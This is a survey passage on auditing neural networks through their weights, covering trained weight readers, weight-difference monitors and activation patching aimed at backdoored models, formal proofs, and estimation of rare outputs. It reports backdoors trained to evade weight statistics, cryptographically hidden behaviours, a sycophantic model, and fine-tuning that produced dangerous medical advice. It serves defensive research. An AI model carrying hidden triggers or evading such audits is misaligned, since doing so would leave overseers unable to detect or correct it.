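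GPT-6 Astra first rescaled the neurons until every weight was a whole number. Rescaling doesn't change what the network computes, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and the outgoing weights can be divided by that number to compensate. GPT-6 Astra then found that pairs of neurons act as counters, which return to the same state after a fixed number of steps, and that other neurons detect when several counters reach particular states at the same step.

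A counter with period $m$ reaches a given state at steps $t$ that leave the same remainder $a$ when divided by $m$, written $t \equiv a \pmod m$. If a detector also requires a second counter, with period $n$, to be in a given state, then $t \equiv b \pmod n$ must hold as well. By the Chinese remainder theorem, both conditions can hold at the same step only if the greatest common divisor of $m$ and $n$ divides $a - b$. If it does, they both hold once every $\operatorname{lcm}(m, n)$ steps, where lcm is the least common multiple.

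For example, suppose the counters have periods 4 and 6. If the detector requires remainders 1 and 3, it fires at step 9 and every 12 steps after that. If it requires remainders 0 and 3, it never fires, because the first remainder occurs only on even steps and the second only on odd ones.

In one of the tested networks, two counters with periods 152 and 428 coincide every 16,264 steps. Each coincidence advances a chain of four more counters, which pass on one signal for every 488, 234, 66 and 220 they receive, respectively. The last output therefore has a period of about 27 trillion steps, the product of 16,264 and these four numbers. GPT-6 Astra passed all 20 tasks of this kind without running any of the networks.

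This reasoning can also prove that a neuron is dead. In a run of 1,024 steps, a detector that can never fire looks the same as one that fires every 16,264 steps, but the remainders distinguish them.

The method works because the networks have several properties that a trained language model lacks. They are small, and their roughly 650 parameters are whole numbers times powers of two, so the computer never has to round. With rounding, an error of one billionth per step could grow to 10,000 over $10^{13}$ steps. The networks also take no input, so each has only one history to predict. Finally, they are built from counters, so a short, exact description of them exists.

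Some proofs do carry over to trained networks. In another family of tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to merge the final parts of two photo classifiers without seeing any photos. It found that the numbers entering these parts are never negative, and that about 110 of the 128 neurons in each part have no negative weight or offset. The inputs to these neurons' ReLUs are therefore never negative, so the ReLUs have no effect on any photo. The model replaced these neurons with a much smaller linear map and passed on all 70 attempts. But the researchers had trained some of the neurons to have non-negative weights, and such a clean argument would rarely work for an ordinary network.

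Stored parameters can even contain information about the inputs. One classifier's first normalisation layer records the variance of each of 96 filters over the training photos. If a filter has weights $a_k$ and the 12 colour values it reads have covariance matrix $C$, this variance is

$$\sigma_k^2 = a_k^\top C\, a_k.$$

The matrix has 78 unknown entries, so 96 such equations are enough to find it. GPT-6 Astra used the result to adapt the classifier to photos with missing colour values and passed 49 of 50 attempts. Layer normalisation in language models doesn't store such statistics, so an auditor couldn't use this method on those models.

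Almost all the failures (241 of 243) involved trained networks, and 228 also depended on data that the model never received. One task used two classifiers in which researchers had retrained some neurons. Half of the retrained neurons in each classifier had been trained to respond to artificial images but did nothing on real photos. GPT-6 Astra judged the neurons by their activity on images it had made itself, so the ones that did nothing on real photos looked important. It passed 2 of 10 attempts at the hardest version. Two short programs that used only the weights, and kept the neurons that retraining had changed most, passed 29 of 30 attempts across the three versions with misleading neurons.

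These limits may not last long. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani repeated 30 attempts with newer models, all from tasks on which GPT-6 Astra had done worst. GPT-6 Astra had passed 13 of the 30, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 29. Choosing tasks on which the older model did badly exaggerates the improvement, but probably doesn't explain all of it. Network size is a more serious limit for auditing. The trained networks had at most about 400,000 parameters, and none was a language model.

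*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) gives reasons to distrust a language model's account of what a trained network is for. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, as plain text and without any tools. The model was good at local calculations and, for example, correctly inferred that one network had stopped training after about three updates.

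The model's interpretations relied heavily on familiar datasets. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, has four vehicle classes and six animal classes in a well-known order. When Ahmed moved the vehicle classes to other outputs, the model still identified from the weights that these four outputs belonged together, but it named them according to the usual order and got every name wrong. It also mistook a highly accurate classifier of satellite images for one trained on animal photos.

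Most of these results come from single runs, and a model that can run programs might do better. According to Ahmed, the model in the original MIT report could not identify from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (tending to tell users what they want to hear), but it could when it was allowed to inspect their attention patterns.

When a language model reads a network's weights and gives an exact argument, an auditor can check each step and then rely on the conclusion for every input the argument covers. Without such an argument, the language model's description of a trained network is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

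### Training a model to recognise suspicious weights

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model, the three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, to read the weights of small target transformers. Each target had one layer and about 2,000 parameters, not counting the token embeddings. A small trained layer converts each row of a target's weight matrices into a vector that the language model can process like a token.

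Researchers first taught a language model to predict a target network's output from that network's weights. The language model failed to learn to compute a whole MLP layer in one step, reaching only the 45% accuracy possible without using that layer's weights. When ordinary code handled the nonlinear steps and the language model only multiplied weights by vectors, accuracy on new targets reached 99%.

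For auditing, the researchers trained another version to answer 17 fixed questions, such as whether the target has dead neurons or unusually large attention weights. The training targets were either normal or had harmless defects, and none had a backdoor. The researchers then tested this version on 50 clean and 50 backdoored targets, combining its answers to 13 questions into one suspicion score. For backdoors with the trigger at the first token, the score had an AUROC of 0.93 (guessing would give 0.5).

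A harder test mixed four types of backdoor. The table compares the trained reader with a hand-designed statistic that measures how strong and concentrated the attention layer's output weights are.

| Type of backdoor | Trained reader | Hand-made statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the first token | 0.889 | 0.927 |
| The same, trained to evade weight statistics | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Trigger at the last token | 0.744 | 0.516 |
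| Trigger at the first token, much weaker training | 0.774 | 0.445 |

The statistic works well on some kinds of backdoor and fails on others. The trained reader is more consistent, with an overall AUROC of 0.81. That consistency matters to an auditor who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect.

Its false alarms would still be a problem in practice. At the setting that catches 94% of first-token backdoors, it also flags 20% of clean models. If 10 of 1,000 models had such backdoors, it would flag about 9 of them along with 198 clean ones. A flag is a reason to look more closely, and the lack of one is weak evidence of safety. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the reader detects statistical signs that tend to accompany backdoors, not the backdoors themselves. They also hypothesize that weights are equally readable at the scale of large language models, but their experiments don't test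 this.

### Looking at what fine-tuning changed

An auditor who has both a fine-tuned model and the original can examine the difference between their weights, which is often much simpler than the weights themselves. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use this difference to decide which activations to monitor. For each attention and MLP output matrix, they split the change into simple pieces,

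$$W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

The singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into pieces. Piece $i$ reads along $v_i$, writes along $u_i$ and has size $\sigma_i$. The method keeps the write directions of the 20 largest pieces per matrix, which gives 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers.

They then run the model on ordinary conversations and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction taken from the weights. They flag a later input as unusual if its similarity to any direction falls outside the range recorded for that direction.

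The expected number of false alarms follows from a simple argument. If $n$ inputs come from the same source, each is equally likely to have the highest value along a given direction, so the chance that the newest one sets a record is $1/n$. The same is true of the lowest value. With $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about

$$\frac{2t}{n}.$$

For 1,280 directions, the formula guarantees a rate below 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The actual rate can be much lower because one unusual input often sets records in many directions at once.

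Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine set-ups in which a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. They report that the method flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to triggered prompts, with false alarms below 1%, but their results table includes one set-up in which it flagged only 66.67%. They think this is because two of that model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary conversations and had already widened the recorded ranges. The method worked much better when they repeated the test with different trigger words.

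The method also partly detects concepts that unlearning has suppressed. In three unlearned models, it flagged between 36.21% and 95.42% of responses about the removed topics.

The direction of the weight change seems to provide information that the size of the activation change does not. On five backdoored models, the method flagged 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts. A simpler alarm, based on the overall size of the activation change from fine-tuning, flagged 11.5% to 97.4%.

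The alarm can catch a backdoor the first time someone uses its trigger, but not before. Zhong and Raghunathan say plainly that an auditor who examines the model beforehand, using conversations without the trigger, won't find the backdoor. If no alarm goes off, the tested inputs did not strongly use the monitored directions, but the model may still have a backdoor.

They also ran three popular chat models on a million conversations and had a language model describe the most extreme examples for each direction. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one or two in OLMo and Llama, and in a separate test it used emoji most often, in 50% of responses. The counts were less useful for ranking the other two, since OLMo had one emoji direction and used emoji in 26% of responses, while Llama had two and used them in 6%. OLMo also had no direction related to politics, although 1.7% to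 3.7% of its fine-tuning examples were political, so a topic can be in the training data without producing a recognisable direction.

A 2026 experiment used weight changes to choose which components to patch. Fine-tuning had made a version of Qwen2.5-7B give dangerous medical advice. The experimenter divided the model into 1,008 units (784 attention heads and 224 groups of MLP neurons) and ranked them by how much fine-tuning had changed their weights. The experimenter then tested the top 200, one at a time, by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's, and ran a search that combined the units that helped most.

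The result was a set of 17 attention heads. A language model rated the answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which version had written each answer.

| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, with 17 heads patched | 27 | 8 | 1 |

The patch worked well, but the weight changes were a poor guide to it. The rank correlation between how much fine-tuning had changed a unit and how much that unit affected the behaviour was -0.167. The initial ranking may therefore have excluded units that matter more than the chosen ones. According to the experimenter, the fine-tuning trained only MLP weights, yet every chosen unit was an attention head. This is possible because a head with unchanged weights still behaves differently when earlier layers send it different inputs. (It is unclear how such heads could have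 ranked in the top 200 by weight change.)

These results come from one run and a small set of questions. The patched heads also raised the model's preference for correct answers on unrelated science questions, so their effect was not limited to medical questions. More importantly for an audit, the search needs questions that provoke the bad advice, so it can show where to correct a known behaviour but can't discover one that no test has revealed.

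### Proofs that cover every input

A network can pass every test and still have a limit that is obvious from its weights. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language model write small transformers by choosing the weights directly. One of these transformers finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger, using a block of neurons that runs 1,000 times. It was correct on all 2,000 new test examples, which used numbers of up to three digits.

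The weights explain why the network succeeds and where it should start to fail. The slowest three-digit case, 999 and 1, takes exactly 1,000 repeats. The numbers 5,000 and 1 would take more repeats than the network has, so it should fail on them if its input format allows them. Mehta and colleagues warn that perfect test accuracy doesn't guarantee correct answers on all inputs.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of understanding into formal guarantees. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the input.

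The weights show that the attention head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one and copies whatever it attends to, so the models usually output the largest number. This structure makes a much shorter proof possible.

Let $s_i$ be the attention score of the number in position $i$, let $v_i$ be how far copying that number favours some wrong answer over the right one, and let $D$ be the contribution of the path that bypasses the attention head. The model prefers the right answer if

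$$\sum_i e^{s_i}(v_i + D) < 0.$$

Ignoring the effect of position, the sum for the input (50, 10, 20, 30) is exactly the average of the sums for (50, 10, 10, 30) and (50, 20, 20, 30). If the model is right on both of these simpler inputs, it must be right on the original one. Checking inputs with at most three different numbers is therefore enough, and there are at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations of those numbers. The proof handles position by assuming the least favourable order.

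Shorter proofs save more computation by simplifying the model's matrices, but they guarantee less. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ |
| Avoid checking all these combinations | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Also simplify two of the matrices | 61.0% | $2^{21}$ |

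The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. Unlike a sample, it gives a guarantee that covers inputs nobody ran. But it guarantees only average accuracy. A bound of 95.31% allows errors on up to about 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and these could easily include an error caused by a backdoor that responds to a single input. Ruling out such a backdoor would require a proof about that particular behaviour.

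The guarantees weaken because the researchers have to assume the worst about everything they don't understand. When they simplified several matrices separately, each simplification left a small error that looked like noise. In the real model these errors mostly don't reinforce each other, but the researchers had no short proof of this, so they had to assume that they do. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. Interference between features is likely to cause the same problem in larger models.

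Scaling has been slow, partly because earlier researchers had to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how one could generate proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single list of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error at layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l,$$

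where $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can magnify an earlier error and $\delta_l$ is the new error at that layer. The bound grows quickly with depth. If each layer could double an error, an error at the start could be 1,024 times as large after ten layers.

Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. The simplest version of the proof uses only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the rest as error. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total feature strength at an average neuron. Training the crosscoder to concentrate its features raised this share to 80% but increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by 20%.

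The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model, and the researchers say the procedure is not yet practical for large models. Their proposed proof also concerns the model's loss on its training data, so it would measure how well the crosscoder explains the model only on that data. An auditor would need a further argument to cover other inputs.

Another approach is to prove less about a larger model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guarantees about attention heads in pretrained transformers, for example that the same tokens will keep receiving the most attention. Each guarantee holds for all small changes to one input, up to a stated size. An auditor can use it to show that an observation about a head doesn't depend on that exact input, but the head may still behave differently on unrelated inputs.

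### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Gross and colleagues suggest that one might avoid the growth of worst-case errors by assuming that unexplained parts behave typically. This produces an estimate rather than a strict guarantee. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, has developed methods of this kind for outputs too rare to find by sampling.

An auditor can use a neuron's weights to calculate how often it fires, instead of estimating the rate from a sample. Suppose each coordinate of the input $x$ is an independent standard normal number. Then $r \cdot x$ is also normal, with a standard deviation equal to the length of the read vector $r$. If that length is 1 and the offset is -6, the neuron fires only when a standard normal number exceeds 6, which happens for about one in a billion inputs. A sample of ten million inputs would include no such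 case about 99% of the time, and the auditor could then conclude only that the rate is below one in 3.3 million.

Doing this for an entire language model is much harder, because its inputs aren't normally distributed and every layer changes the distribution. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated the probability that a particular token would be the top choice of small transformers with precisely specified input distributions. Estimating a probability of one in a billion to within about 10% by sampling takes roughly 100 billion samples.

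One alternative is importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and corrects for how much more often they appear in the search than normally. It weights each one by its normal probability divided by its probability under the search. Suppose a triggering input normally appears once in a billion samples but makes up 1% of the samples in the search. Each occurrence then counts as one ten-millionth, so ten occurrences in 1,000 samples give an estimate of one in a billion, the correct rate.

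The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the activations or logits from ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. It can give an estimate without finding any input that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate, and both approaches better than ordinary sampling.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found weaknesses in both approaches. They tested models with one, two and four layers on outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero, which an auditor could easily mistake for evidence of safety. Wu and Hilton's evaluation had adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a real auditor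 wouldn't know.

An audit may also fail to find an input that triggers a behaviour because no feasible search could find one. Kabra and colleagues cite a theoretical result that cryptographic methods can hide a behaviour this way, even from an auditor with full access to the weights.

ARC's main extrapolation method, by contrast, tends to overestimate the risk. It splits each activation vector into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder, so a sample of 10,000 activations gives 100 million combinations. But the two parts may not be independent. If a strong first part normally comes with a remainder that cancels it, the method creates combinations that never occur in the model, and these make the estimate too high.

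Parulekar and Liu propose estimating the probability of the rare output in stages. If one activation in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on for nine stages, the probability is $0.1^9$, or one in a billion. At each stage, the method discards the activations below the threshold, copies the others and varies the copies. It draws the variations from a distribution fitted to the model's activations, so the estimate can be wrong where the fit is poor.

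The best method depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the staged method beat the best earlier method in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, ARC's extrapolation method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it. However, none of these estimates is a guaranteed upper limit, and each applies only to the specified distribution of inputs.

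ARC's latest work, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), avoids sampling. It starts with the exact distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, how the weights transform it. It describes each layer's activations by their cumulants, which are their averages, how they vary together, and higher-order measures of how far they depart from a normal distribution. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

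The paper proves that its best method needs less computation than sampling to reach a given average error, by a factor proportional to the network's width, if the network is wide enough and the required error small enough. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the paper's methods beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage, which auditors need most for rare events, grew as the events became rarer.

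These networks were untrained, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The mathematical guarantee is also an average over random networks, so it doesn't cover a network in which training, or an attacker, has arranged the weights to respond to one unusual input.

The estimates can also guide training, because we can calculate how they change with the weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used them to train one network to imitate a random network without running samples through either. They hope similar methods could make catastrophic outputs less likely even when no example appears in training. That would require extending the calculations to trained transformers and to a realistic description of the text they receive.
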